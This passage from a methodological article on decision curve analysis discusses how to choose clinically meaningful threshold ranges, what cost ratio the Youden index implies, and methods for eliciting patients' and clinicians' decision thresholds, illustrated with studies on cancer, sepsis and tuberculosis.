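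Vickers (2023), in *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis*, gives the same advice and describes what happens when people ignore it. In his example, a model for deciding on a cancer biopsy beats the default strategies only at thresholds between 25% and 50%. Typical thresholds for a biopsy are around 10%, so the correct conclusion is that using the model would do more harm than biopsying every patient. Some authors would instead conclude that doctors should use the model with thresholds between 25% and 50%. Others report that the model "showed net benefit over a wide range of threshold probabilities", which is true but irrelevant to the decision.

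Vickers also objects to plotting thresholds that no reasonable person would hold, such as requiring an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. He makes an exception for general prognostic models, which help patients with many kinds of personal decisions, such as whether to retire. For other models, investigators have to name the decision before they can give a range, because the threshold for a blood test is of little use in setting the threshold for an operation.

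*A Systematic Review of the Literature Demonstrates Some Errors* (Capogrosso and Vickers, 2019) provides some evidence on how often authors make mistakes like these. Capogrosso and Vickers drew up a list of six errors from an informal reading of the literature, then searched it systematically. They found that 92% of studies interpreted their decision curves correctly and 81% clearly stated the clinical decision. Reporting was worse on overfitting, which makes a model look better on the data used to build it than on new patients. Among studies that corrected their model's performance for overfitting, 61% did not make clear whether they had also corrected the decision curve. The 92% suggests that most authors can read the graph, but an author can read a curve correctly over a range of thresholds that makes no clinical sense.

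### Ranges in recent studies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show how researchers choose ranges, though they are too few to show how common each approach is. The simplest approach is to plot almost every threshold. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for patients about to have a CT scan of the heart's arteries. The model estimates the probability that doctors will later send the patient for angiography, an invasive examination. A high estimate might justify skipping the scan. The authors plotted thresholds from 0 to 95%, and the model's advantage over both default strategies was clearest between about 10% and 30%.

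Chunta and colleagues point out in their discussion that a false positive puts a patient through an invasive procedure they would not otherwise have had, while a false negative means one extra scan. They conclude that the relevant thresholds lie above about 50%. Only 8 of the 8,823 patients in their main dataset had an estimate that high, so the model cannot identify a group who should skip the scan, although a reader who saw only the graph might conclude that the model works. Their reasoning about thresholds is sound and needed no data, so they could have done it first and plotted only the thresholds that mattered.

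*Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* defines the "reasonable interval" of thresholds as the range between the points where the model's curve crosses those of the default strategies. The intervals for its three models were 12% to 60%, 22% to 43% and 12% to 37%. Evaluating a model over this interval cannot show that it does worse than either default, because the interval consists of exactly the thresholds at which the model beats both.

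Hoessly (2026) shows in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that a model beats treating no one if the share of true cases among the patients it selects is higher than the threshold, and beats treating everyone if the share among the patients it leaves out is lower than the threshold. Both shares depend on the model and the patients, not on how bad anyone thinks a missed diagnosis is. The retinopathy paper cites "clinically useful" intervals of 21% to 51%, 2% to 85% and 11% to 95% from earlier studies of Chinese patients. At a threshold of 2%, a missed case is as bad as 49 false alarms, while at 85%, a false alarm is almost six times as bad as a missed case. One group of doctors is unlikely to hold both views about the same eye disease.

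The crossing points also change with prevalence. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* (2025) reports a possible benefit at thresholds from 10% to 60%. The researchers recruited patients with and without sepsis separately, so 33.8% of their sample had it, compared with 5% to 15% of patients in a real emergency department. They warn that their thresholds would not carry over to practice. When fewer patients have sepsis, the share of cases falls among both the selected and the unselected patients, so both crossing points shift to lower thresholds, even though a doctor's willingness to treat suspected sepsis does not depend on how the sample was recruited.

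Zhang (2026), in *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, took the range directly from the prevalence. About 67.5% of the 421 older people in the study scored below the cut-off on a short cognitive test, and Zhang plotted thresholds within 20 percentage points of that figure, from 47.5% to 87.5%. The model is meant to decide who should have a fuller assessment, so a threshold of 87.5% implies that one unnecessary assessment is seven times as bad as missing one person with impairment. Even a threshold of 47.5% implies that the two errors are almost equally bad. Thorough assessments use scarce staff time, as Zhang notes, but that hardly justifies a ratio of seven. The urologist also used a prevalence, but as evidence of how doctors behave when they know that a man's risk is about 5%, whereas the prevalence in Zhang's sample only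 indicates how many participants were impaired.

Two other studies from 2026 come closer to the guidance. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* considers thresholds of roughly 5% to 30% relevant for diabetes screening, because in this range a general practitioner cannot confidently decide from an examination alone whether to order a confirmatory blood test. In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify cell samples from breast lumps, where a positive result would lead to an expert review or a tissue examination. They plotted thresholds from 5% to 95% but specified in advance that they would mainly interpret those from 5% to 30%. They stated that a missed cancer counts for about 19 unnecessary follow-ups at the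 5% threshold and 2.33 at the 30% threshold. Readers who think a missed cancer is worse than 19 unnecessary follow-ups can therefore see that the range does not go low enough for them.

Where a threshold falls within that range can still matter. Li and colleagues report two ways of setting cut-offs for one of their models. Based on the reported sensitivity and specificity, the first missed 8 of 212 cancers and raised 3 false alarms among 357 benign samples, while the second missed 2 cancers and raised 48 false alarms. The second therefore finds six more cancers but raises 45 more false alarms, or 7.5 for each extra cancer found. The second is better for anyone whose threshold is below about 12%, and the first is better above that.

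### The cost ratio hidden in the Youden index

Li and colleagues chose the first set of cut-offs by maximising the Youden index, the statistical rule that worked well in the Framingham example only for people whose threshold was near the prevalence. The net benefit formula shows why. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues write it in terms of sensitivity and specificity:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × pt / (1 − pt)

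Suppose the threshold pt equals the prevalence. The weight pt/(1 − pt) is then prevalence/(1 − prevalence), and the factor (1 − prevalence) cancels:

Net benefit = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = prevalence × Youden index

The cut-off with the highest Youden index is the best one for a person whose threshold equals the prevalence. If the scores are calibrated, the best cut-off for anyone is their own threshold, so the Youden index is highest at a cut-off equal to the prevalence. Choosing this cut-off means treating a missed case as (1 − prevalence)/prevalence times as harmful as a false positive. This ratio is the number of people without the disease for each person who has it.

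In real data, the Youden cut-off falls fairly close to the outcome rate. Chunta and colleagues found a cut-off of 13.4% in a dataset where doctors referred 13.2% of patients for angiography. That cut-off treats a missed referral as 6.5 times as bad as an unnecessary one, although they argue that the unnecessary procedure is worse. The two five-year retinopathy models had cut-offs of 24% and 20%, with incidences of 25% and 17% respectively. The ten-year model had a wider gap, with a cut-off of 32% and an incidence of 40%. Small samples and imperfect calibration can cause such gaps.

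The implied ratio changes with the setting even if the disease and the treatment stay the same. It is 1.5 to 1 in a specialist clinic where 40% of patients have the disease, and 99 to 1 in a screening programme where 1% have it. A developer who used the index for an AI safety classifier would accept a ratio of 999 to 1 if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, and the ratio would be the same whether those requests involved rude messages or biological weapons.

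Choosing the threshold at which a model gains the most over the default strategies also usually means choosing the prevalence. In *Beyond Sarcopenia*, Daza-Arana, Liscano and colleagues (2026) studied 130 Colombian adults with lasting symptoms after COVID-19, 70% of whom had some functional limitation. Their model is meant to help decide whom to assess for rehabilitation. They set a range of 30% to 90% in advance, but then adopted a threshold of 70% because the gain was largest there, at 0.287. At that threshold, the sensitivity was 0.692 and the specificity 0.718, which gives a Youden index of 0.410. Multiplying this by the prevalence of 0.70 gives 0.287, the same as the reported gain.

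For any calibrated model, the gain over the better default is largest when the threshold equals the prevalence. Below the prevalence, the better default is to act on everyone, and the model's gain from avoiding false positives grows as the threshold rises, because each false positive weighs more. Above the prevalence, the better default is to act on no one, and the same increase in weight shrinks the gain. Daza-Arana and colleagues repeated their selection on 1,000 resamples of the data and got a median threshold of 71%. They took this as a sign of stability, but the threshold was stable because the prevalence changed little between resamples.

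A threshold of 70% means that one unnecessary referral is as bad as missing 2.3 people who need help. The model would miss 28 of the 91 people with a limitation, and half of the people it did not refer would have one. The authors acknowledge this weakness and call their analysis exploratory. For anyone with a threshold below 38%, referring everyone would have been at least as good as using the model.

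The results for ADNEX show how much harm choosing a threshold by a statistical criterion can do. Wynants and colleagues report its sensitivity and specificity at three thresholds in a dataset where 41% of the women had cancer. The thresholds are 6%, which follows from their cost estimates, 31%, which gave the fewest misclassifications, and 41%, which equals the prevalence. The last three columns of the table convert these results to 1,000 women, 410 of them with cancer, and apply the same cost estimates.

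| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | Unnecessary operations | Deaths or severe morbidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 100% | 0% | 0 | 590 | 91 |
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 | 80 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 | 105 |
| 41% | 83% | 88% | 70 | 71 | 121 |

Moving the cut-off from 6% to 41% avoids 159 unnecessary operations but misses 62 more cancers. That is fewer than three unnecessary operations avoided for each additional cancer missed, whereas the cost estimates would justify up to 16 unnecessary operations to find one cancer. On these estimates, using the model with either statistical cut-off leads to worse outcomes than operating on all 1,000 women without it.

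The sum of sensitivity and specificity is slightly higher at 20% and 31% than at 41%, probably because ADNEX underestimated medium risks in this dataset. The reported figures imply that roughly half of the women with estimates between 31% and 41% had cancer. Such underestimation would also explain why the fewest misclassifications occurred at 31%, rather than at 50% as expected with calibrated scores. Wynants and colleagues add that cut-offs derived from data vary by chance between samples, which is a further reason not to rely on them.

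### Averaging over the range

Even within a sensible range, the curves may cross, so that no single option is best throughout. Some researchers then combine the net benefit across the range into a single number. In 2016, Talluri and Shete proposed doing this with the weighted area under the net benefit curve. The analyst multiplies the net benefit at each threshold by the share of patients who have that threshold, then adds up the results. Using an unweighted area would mean assuming that patients' thresholds are spread evenly over the range, which Talluri and Shete considered unrealistic. Their method estimates the distribution of thresholds without collecting new data. However, predictions and outcomes contain no information about how patients weigh a miss against a false alarm, so the estimate depends on an assumption.

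Flores and colleagues limit the Brier score to a chosen interval of thresholds, and their version is simple to compute. For a range of 5% to 20%, the analyst raises every prediction below 5% to 5%, lowers every prediction above 20% to 20%, and calculates the usual Brier score. The analyst then subtracts a constant that is the same for every model and divides by twice the width of the range to get the average regret. The method works because patients with predicted risks of 40% and 90% get the same treatment at every threshold in the range, so the difference between their predictions should not affect the score.

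Average net benefit across a range of thresholds can be higher for a strategy that is worse at a typical threshold. In the prostate marker example, with thresholds spread evenly from 5% to 20%, using the marker has an average net benefit about 0.6 true positives per 100 men higher than biopsying everyone, so an analyst who saw only the average would recommend the marker. Yet biopsying everyone is better at a threshold of 10%, which the urologist in the 2016 paper considered typical. The average also depends heavily on how thresholds are distributed. If more than about 60% of urologists had thresholds between 5% and 10%, with the rest between 10% and 20%, biopsying everyone would have the higher average. An investigator would have to survey many urologists to learn the distribution. An individual urologist choosing between the two strategies only needs to know whether their own threshold is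 above or below 11%, where the curves cross.

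## How can a person's threshold be elicited?

Most people have never put a number on the risk at which they would act, so even a urologist may not know whether their threshold is above or below 11%. Researchers can ask for the threshold directly, ask about the harm H and the benefit B separately and calculate H/(H + B), or infer the threshold from the person's choices.

### Asking for the threshold itself

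The most direct method is to ask at what probability of disease the person would act, since the answer is the threshold itself. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues start with extreme risks, where the decision is easy. Almost nobody would want a prostate biopsy at a 1% risk of high-grade cancer or refuse one at 99%. The interviewer then raises the low risk and lowers the high one until the doctor is no longer sure. Some doctors will be unsure over an interval, say from 8% to 15%, but this matters little because a decision curve only needs a range of thresholds.

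People can state a threshold more easily when the consequences are written out. *Application of GRADE* (Hsu, Brożek and colleagues, 2011) describes how a panel of 22 people used GRADE, a widely adopted framework for turning evidence into recommendations, to prepare a guideline on diagnosing cow's milk allergy. The panel spelled out what happens to a child after each correct or incorrect result. A child with a missed allergy may have a severe reaction at home, while a child with a false positive result may end up on an unnecessary diet that leads to nutritional deficits. The organisers then emailed the members an explanation of thresholds, four detailed scenarios, the probabilities of the outcomes and estimates of costs, and asked for their thresholds in each scenario. They told the members that the scenarios simplified real life and that the answers would depend on personal values.

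Asking people directly for their threshold assumes that they have one, can report it, and have a good feel for small probabilities. Someone whose real threshold is 2% might answer 5% because it is a rounder number. That answer implies that they consider a missed case 19 times as bad as a false positive, when their real threshold implies 49 times.

The interviewer must also make clear what else the doctor could do. Hsu and colleagues asked for two thresholds, one below which a doctor would stop testing and rule out the allergy, and one above which they would start treatment. Neither is the threshold pt in the net benefit formula, which applies when the only choice is between acting and not acting. de Rooij and colleagues show how to calculate both from pt and the accuracy of the available test. In terms of odds, their formulas become:

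Odds at the test threshold = pt/(1 − pt) × (1 − specificity)/sensitivity

Odds at the treatment threshold = pt/(1 − pt) × specificity/(1 − sensitivity)

Suppose a doctor has a pt of 10% and access to a free, harmless test with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Testing is worthwhile for patients whose risk is between about 0.8% and 26%. Below that range, even a positive result would leave the risk under 10%, and above it, even a negative result would leave the risk over 10%. The doctor could therefore consistently say that they would treat without testing above 26% when the test is available, and above 10% when it isn't. An analyst who took the 26% for pt would infer that the doctor considers a missed case about 3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, instead of 9 times.

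### Counting people instead of stating a probability

In their 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues ask for the largest number of men a doctor would biopsy to find one high-grade cancer. If the answer is n, the threshold is 1/n. This suits people who are uncomfortable with probabilities, but the threshold depends on how the question is worded. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, an article on a rapid test for tuberculosis, asks how many patients without the disease a doctor would treat to save one who has it. Here n counts only the false positives, so it is how many times worse a missed case is than an unnecessary treatment, and the threshold is 1/(n + 1). An answer of 4 means a threshold of 25% in the biopsy question and 20% in the tuberculosis question.

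The word "save" can also distort the elicited threshold. The article uses it for any true positive, but treatment does not save every patient who has the disease. Suppose a doctor would accept 19 unnecessary treatments for each life saved, and treatment saves half of the patients with tuberculosis. Saving one life then takes two true positives, so the doctor accepts 9.5 false positives for each true positive. The threshold is about 9.5%, but an analyst who took 19 as the number of false positives per true positive would calculate 5%.

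A count question also assumes that the respondent is thinking of people who all have the same borderline risk. The doctor quoted in the 2019 guide makes this explicit by referring to patients with similar health and similar views on biopsy. A urologist might instead recall that about one in four of his biopsies finds a high-grade cancer, and answer "four". He would then be giving his average yield, not his threshold, which must be lower than 25% if some of the men he biopsied had a lower risk than that.

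### Valuing the four outcomes separately

Health economists have standard methods for measuring how good or bad a state of health is, and these can supply the four utilities in the threshold formula. In the standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living in a given state of health for sure and taking a gamble that leads to either full health or immediate death. The interviewer varies the chance of full health until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If this happens at a 90% chance of full health, the state has a utility of 0.90, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

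The time trade-off replaces the gamble with a choice between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. Someone who considers nine healthy years as good as ten years with incontinence gives incontinence a utility of 9/10, or 0.90. The standard gamble assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires, while the usual time trade-off calculation assumes that each year of life is worth the same as the next.

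Suppose a respondent's answers give utilities of 1.00 for a healthy person left alone, 0.98 for a healthy person who has unnecessary treatment, 0.90 for a treated patient and 0.60 for an untreated one. H is then 0.02 and B is 0.30, so the threshold is 0.02/0.32, or about 6%. If the respondent had valued unnecessary treatment at 0.97, the threshold would have been 0.03/0.33, or about 9%. The threshold depends heavily on a small difference between two states close to full health, which is the hardest part to elicit. Few people can say whether they would accept a 2% or a 3% risk of death to avoid the effects of unnecessary treatment.

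In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) object that both methods take a long time, are hard to understand and can give biased results. They note that a rating scale is easier to use, but a person who rates one state of health at a time never has to trade one outcome against another.

### Computing the threshold from outcome data

Analysts can also calculate H and B from published death and complication rates, as Wynants and colleagues did for the ovarian cancer model. This method needs no respondent if everyone accepts that the outcomes can be added up. In *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2014), Sreeramareddy and colleagues interviewed physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients with suspected tuberculosis but no bacteria visible in their sputum under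 a microscope. They compared four calculations. One uses only the physicians' regret ratings. Two leave out regret and use rates of death and illness from the disease and the treatment, taken either from the physicians' estimates or from the literature. The fourth is a hybrid. In *Decision threshold models in medical decision making* (2024), Scarffe, Coates and colleagues find that researchers define "hybrid" loosely, but usually mean a model that keeps the expected utility formula and lets the decision-maker weight the outcomes.

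An invented example shows how such a weight can change the threshold. Suppose that 40% of untreated tuberculosis patients die, that 5% die of the disease despite treatment, and that the drugs kill another 0.5% of everyone who takes them. If all deaths count equally, B is 40 − 5.5 = 34.5 and H is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5/35, or 1.4%. If a physician instead considers it five times as bad to kill a person who never had tuberculosis as to lose a patient in any other way, H rises to 2.5 and the threshold to about 7%, with the same death rates.

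This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the rarest harm. If the drugs killed 0.25% of patients instead of 0.5%, the unweighted threshold would fall by half. De Rooij and colleagues point out that deaths from treatment are too rare for clinicians to estimate well. The calculation also leaves out effects nobody has measured, such as stigma or lost income.

### Two scales for regret

Tsalatsanis and colleagues, who include Vickers, wanted to keep the simplicity of a rating scale while making people consider both errors. They define regret as the difference in utility between the outcome of the action taken and the outcome of the action that, in hindsight, would have been right. The respondent gives two ratings from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret they could feel). One is for failing to give a treatment that turns out to have been necessary, which they call regret of omission.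 The other is for giving a treatment that turns out to have been unnecessary, or regret of commission. The threshold is

pt = 1 / (1 + omission/commission) = commission / (commission + omission)

A physician who rates regret of omission at 60 and regret of commission at 30 considers failing to treat twice as bad as treating unnecessarily, so the threshold is 30/(30 + 60), or 33%. This is the formula derived earlier from four utilities, H/(H + B), with regret of commission as H and regret of omission as B. As with the regret that Flores and colleagues calculate, the strategy with the lowest expected regret has the highest net benefit, so thresholds from the two scales can be used directly in an ordinary decision curve.

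Regret is defined by comparing failing to treat a sick patient with treating that same patient. In the ovarian cancer example, the surgeon mistakenly compared failing to treat with perfect health. Asking about treatment that "in retrospect, you should have given" helps people avoid this mistake, though some may still make it.

Dividing one rating by the other is the weak point. To call 60 twice as bad as 30, an analyst must assume that the respondent used the scale like a ruler, with equal steps and a true zero. Many people probably use such scales more loosely, to say that one thing is bad and another is rather less bad. The scale also limits the ratios people can express. With whole numbers, the most extreme nonzero ratings are 100 and 1, which give a threshold of about 1%, so nobody can express a ratio of 1,000 to 1. A rating of 0 for commission gives a threshold of 0%, meaning that the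 physician would treat everyone. Tsalatsanis and colleagues mistakenly write that it gives 100%.

They ask about regret as a whole rather than about particular outcomes such as death or a heart attack, because most treatments have many good and bad effects and they doubt that anyone can accurately trade these off one by one. The drawback is that nobody can tell afterwards which effects the physician had in mind.

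Patients can answer the same kind of question. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) reworded the scales for terminally ill people choosing between further treatment and hospice care. The event is death within six months, and the action is referral to a hospice. A patient rates the regret of continuing unnecessary treatment and the regret of entering a hospice when treatment could still have prolonged life. Ratings of 50 and 25 again give a threshold of 33%, so this patient would choose the hospice if the risk of dying within six months were at least that high. The extended formula lets analysts add separate estimates of the harm of treatment and of hospice care, but this counts side effects twice if the patient already considered them when rating regret.

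In the 2010 paper, Tsalatsanis and colleagues also ask how much error a physician can tolerate. If 100 men each have a 20% risk of cancer, 20 of them should have a biopsy. One hypothetical physician would tolerate failing to recommend it to 1 of those 20, or 5%. Tsalatsanis and colleagues conclude that this physician could comfortably forgo a biopsy for any man with a risk below 5%. The same physician's regret ratings were 50 and 10, which give a threshold of about 17%. The two numbers differ because the 5% measures tolerance for one kind of error, while the threshold compares both kinds and is the only one of the two that can be converted to a cost ratio.

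### Dividing 100 points in a group

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, adapted a technique that social scientists use to reach a consensus. They tried it in classes of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, on three decisions: whether to treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis, switch an HIV patient to a second line of drugs, or isolate someone who might have COVID-19. A session has five steps:

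1. Participants list every harm of acting when it is unnecessary and every harm of not acting when it is necessary.
2. The group rewrites the lists as clear statements that do not overlap and that together cover all the harm.
3. Each participant rates how important it is to avoid each harm.
4. The group discusses the ratings.
5. Each participant divides 100 points among all the harms.

A participant's threshold is the percentage of points they give to the harms of false positives. Someone who gives 25 points to the harms of unnecessary treatment and 75 to the harms of missed disease has a threshold of 25%, and weighs missed disease three times as heavily as unnecessary treatment. Participants do not score benefits separately, because the benefit of treating a sick patient is avoiding the harms of missed disease.

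The group's threshold is the average of the individual thresholds, and the choice to average thresholds rather than cost ratios matters when people disagree. If one participant has a threshold of 1% and another 49%, the average is 25%, which is a cost ratio of 3 to 1. Averaging their cost ratios of about 99 and 1 instead gives 50 to 1, which is a threshold of about 2%. There is no neutral way to average such different opinions, so a report of a session should include the individual thresholds.

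The discussion brings out harms that an individual would forget, and unlike the regret scales, the points show where the threshold came from. Participants can also assign points to harms that nobody has measured. The task is hard for them, however, because the points must reflect both the severity and the likelihood of each harm. If one unnecessary treatment in 1,000 is fatal, the risk of death should get a thousandth of the weight of a death. Jacobs and colleagues noticed that participants argued strongly for avoiding death even when it was very unlikely. Memorable stories about real patients also seemed to raise the weight of harms such as stigma, while the spread of infection to unknown people remained abstract.

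The list of harms can influence the result. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that participants who thought of few harms of a false positive gave those harms too few points in total, and that the threshold would have been higher if the facilitator had mentioned more of them. Facilitators can also sway a group by spending more time on one type of harm. If the group repeats the weighing after seeing its results, people can correct themselves, but they may also conform to the majority.

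### Inferring the threshold from decisions about described patients

Doctors are more used to deciding about patients than to dividing points. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) gave 200 clinicians vignettes, short descriptions of patients who might have influenza, pneumonia or one of three other conditions. The researchers randomly varied the probability of disease and asked the clinicians whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. The results for two of the five conditions, deep vein thrombosis and urinary tract infection, were hard to interpret, perhaps because of poor wording.

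Cai, Ebell and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, used the method with 202 clinicians in the United States. Each clinician read three vignettes about a 35-year-old woman who had fallen ill 24 hours earlier and was consulting them remotely. The vignettes varied her symptoms and how common influenza was in the community, but kept her age, sex and duration of illness the same so that these could not influence the decision. Her probability of influenza, calculated from a published risk score, ranged from 3% to 63%. Without seeing this figure, the clinicians estimated the probability themselves and then chose between treatment of symptoms at home, a visit to the surgery later that day, and immediate treatment for influenza. They then learned the calculated probability and the result of a home test, and decided again.

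To find the threshold, analysts fit a logistic regression, which describes how the share of clinicians who act, q, rises with the probability of disease, p:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × p

A logistic regression can model the log-odds that a clinician acts as a + b × risk, where risk is the patient's probability of disease. The threshold is the risk at which half of the decisions are to act. The log-odds are zero there, so the threshold is −a/b. If a is −3 and b is 10, the threshold is 30%, and about 12% of clinicians would act at a risk of 10% and about 88% at a risk of 50%. Cai and colleagues fitted one curve for the decision to do anything beyond treating symptoms and another for the decision to treat for influenza at once. Their regression allowed for some clinicians being readier to act than others.

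Respondents never have to name a threshold or compare harms, but the analyst has to make several assumptions, including whose probability to use. Only 23% of the clinicians' initial estimates were within a quarter of the calculated probability, and 56% were above that range. If a clinician believes that a patient has a 30% risk when the score gives 15%, and is just willing to treat, the threshold is 30% on the clinician's scale and 15% on the score's. The 30% better reflects how the clinician weighs the errors, while the 15% better predicts what the clinician will do with such patients. Cai and colleagues used the clinicians' own estimates for the first decision, while Jacobs and colleagues used probabilities agreed by four experts for their tuberculosis vignettes.

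Another assumption is that the 50% point is meaningful for a group. If half of the clinicians act at any risk above 10% and the other half only above 50%, the fitted curve may cross the 50% point at a risk near 30%, a threshold that none of them has. Three vignettes per clinician are too few to estimate individual thresholds. The method also fails if decisions do not depend on the probability, because b is then close to zero and −a/b does not estimate a threshold. Jacobs and colleagues saw no clear link between probability and action in a few of their participants. If clinicians can choose a test or a visit as a middle option, the regression gives the test and treatment thresholds, which the analyst has to convert before calculating a cost ratio.

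### Making people choose between packages

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature contributed to the choices. To get a cost ratio, researchers can describe screening programmes by the number of cancers they miss and the number of unnecessary biopsies they cause per 1,000 people. The model gives each programme a utility:

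Utility = b₁ × missed cancers + b₂ × unnecessary biopsies

Both coefficients should be negative. The predicted odds of choosing the first of two programmes are e raised to the power of the difference in their utilities. The cost ratio is b₁/b₂, the number of unnecessary biopsies that respondents would accept to avoid one missed cancer.

Suppose b₁ is −0.45 and b₂ is −0.05. A missed cancer then counts as much as nine unnecessary biopsies, so the threshold is 10%. Programme A misses 3 cancers and causes 100 unnecessary biopsies, and programme B misses 5 and causes 60. Their utilities are −6.35 and −5.25, so about 75% of respondents should choose B. B avoids 20 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer it misses, which is more than the nine needed to offset a missed cancer.

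*A labelled discrete choice experiment adds realism to the choices presented* (Kruijshaar, Essink-Bot and colleagues, 2009) shows what such a study demands of patients. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 297 people who had recently had an endoscopy, some of whom had Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that increases the risk of oesophageal cancer. Each patient chose 15 times between two surveillance schemes and no surveillance. The schemes differed in the type of test, the number of tests in ten years and the remaining risk of dying of the cancer. To check whether patients understood the task, the researchers telephoned them and offered to go through the first three choices together.

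The design of this study also shows why exchange rates can be hard to estimate. In a pilot, unrealistic options confused patients, such as frequent endoscopies that prevented fewer deaths than a less thorough test. Kruijshaar and colleagues therefore tied each combination of test and frequency to a single, realistic risk of death. This made the choices easier to believe, but the risk no longer varied independently of the testing, so the model gave a utility for each whole scheme rather than separate coefficients that an analyst could divide. Researchers who want to estimate how many times worse one error is than the other have to vary the two errors separately, at the risk of presenting programmes that patients find unrealistic.

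The ratio also assumes that people will accept more missed cancers to avoid enough biopsies. A respondent who always chooses the programme with the fewest missed cancers, however many biopsies it causes, has no finite ratio within the range of the options. A linear formula further assumes that the tenth missed cancer is as bad as the first.

### What people should do and what they actually do

de Rooij and colleagues call a method prescriptive if it calculates the best threshold from harms and benefits, and descriptive if it derives the threshold from clinical practice or an imitation of it. Computation from outcome data is clearly prescriptive, and vignettes are clearly descriptive. Scarffe and colleagues separate methods by timing instead. Researchers can estimate a threshold before a decision, most often from a theory of regret, or infer it afterwards, most often by regression. A direct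 question can fall on either side, because a doctor who says "10%" may mean the risk at which treatment is right or the risk at which they usually treat. An interviewer should therefore say which one they want.

The two kinds of method may give different answers even when applied correctly. A doctor who follows a guideline will treat the patient in a vignette when the guideline recommends treatment, whatever they think of the harms. Their answer then reflects the guideline writers' threshold. Jacobs and colleagues note that an analyst could have calculated that threshold without a survey, and advise telling participants to answer as if no guidelines existed. Doctors may also act partly to avoid blame or retaliation, which a calculation of the patient's interests should leave out.

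Behaviour can also reflect mistaken estimates of risk. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) cite evidence that physicians estimate individual patients' risks inaccurately and do not use thresholds when they make decisions. They doubt that thresholds can tell physicians how to act, but consider them useful for comparing physicians with each other or with a proposed standard.

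A prescriptive threshold is in principle the better choice for a decision curve, because the curve is meant to show which model would lead to the best outcomes. A threshold copied from current practice could reproduce the habits that the model is meant to improve. But a calculated threshold that omits real harms is no better, and if experienced clinicians all reject a threshold, the formula may be missing something. There is no independent standard for deciding whether the clinicians or the formula is wrong.

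| Method | What the respondent does | Threshold | Type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Names the lowest risk at which they would act | The answer | Either | Small probabilities are hard to tell apart |
| Count question | Says how many people they would act on to find one true case | 1/n, or 1/(n + 1) if n counts only false positives | Either | People may report their average yield |
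| Standard gamble or time trade-off | Values four states of health | H/(H + B) | Prescriptive | Small errors in H change the result greatly |
| Outcome data | Nothing, or weights the outcomes | H/(H + B) | Prescriptive | Leaves out unmeasured harms |
| Regret scales | Rates the regret of each error from 0 to 100 | Commission/(commission + omission) | Prescriptive | Ratings may not be proportional to harm |
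| Group weighing | Lists harms and divides 100 points among them | Share of points for false positives | Prescriptive | Depends on the list and the facilitator |
| Vignettes | Decides about described patients | −a/b, where half would act | Descriptive | Reflects guidelines, habits and misjudged risks |
| Discrete choice experiment | Chooses between options with different numbers of errors | 1/(1 + b₁/b₂) | Descriptive | Some people refuse to trade one error for the other |

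## Do different ways of asking give the same answer?

Without an independent standard, researchers can only check the methods for eliciting thresholds against each other. They have done this most often for tuberculosis, where the threshold for starting treatment ranges from 2% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

### Tuberculosis in Rwanda and South Asia

de Rooij and colleagues compare two studies of patients who have symptoms of tuberculosis but no bacteria visible in their sputum. In Rwanda, researchers asked 18 clinicians and 10 public health specialists how probable the disease would have to be before they would treat it. The median answer was 52.5%. The researchers also asked how often the disease and its treatment cause death or illness, how bad these outcomes are and what treatment costs. The threshold calculated from all of these answers was 11.9%, and it fell to 2.8% when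 the researchers left out cost and regret. Published rates of death and illness gave 2.7%.

The other study, *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, covered 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, with a median age of 28. Interviewers asked them to rate the harm of each error from 1 to 10, rather than name a probability. The median ratings were 9 for leaving a patient with tuberculosis untreated and 3 for treating someone without it. The median ratio was 3 to 1, which gives a threshold of 25%. Calculated thresholds were lower, between 2.0% and 5.9%.

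| Study | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Stated probability | 52.5% | 0.9 to 1 |
| Rwanda | Respondents' estimates, with cost and regret | 11.9% | 7 to 1 |
| Rwanda | Respondents' estimates, without cost and regret | 2.8% | 35 to 1 |
| Rwanda | Published rates | 2.7% | 36 to 1 |
| South Asia | Ratings of the two errors | 25% | 3 to 1 |
| South Asia | Respondents' estimates, with regret | 2.0% | 49 to 1 |
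| South Asia | Respondents' estimates, without regret | 2.9% | 33 to 1 |
| South Asia | Published rates | 5.9% | 16 to 1 |

Taken literally, the stated threshold in Rwanda means that unnecessary treatment is slightly worse than leaving tuberculosis untreated. But the same people's estimates of the consequences imply that leaving it untreated is 35 times as bad as treating unnecessarily.

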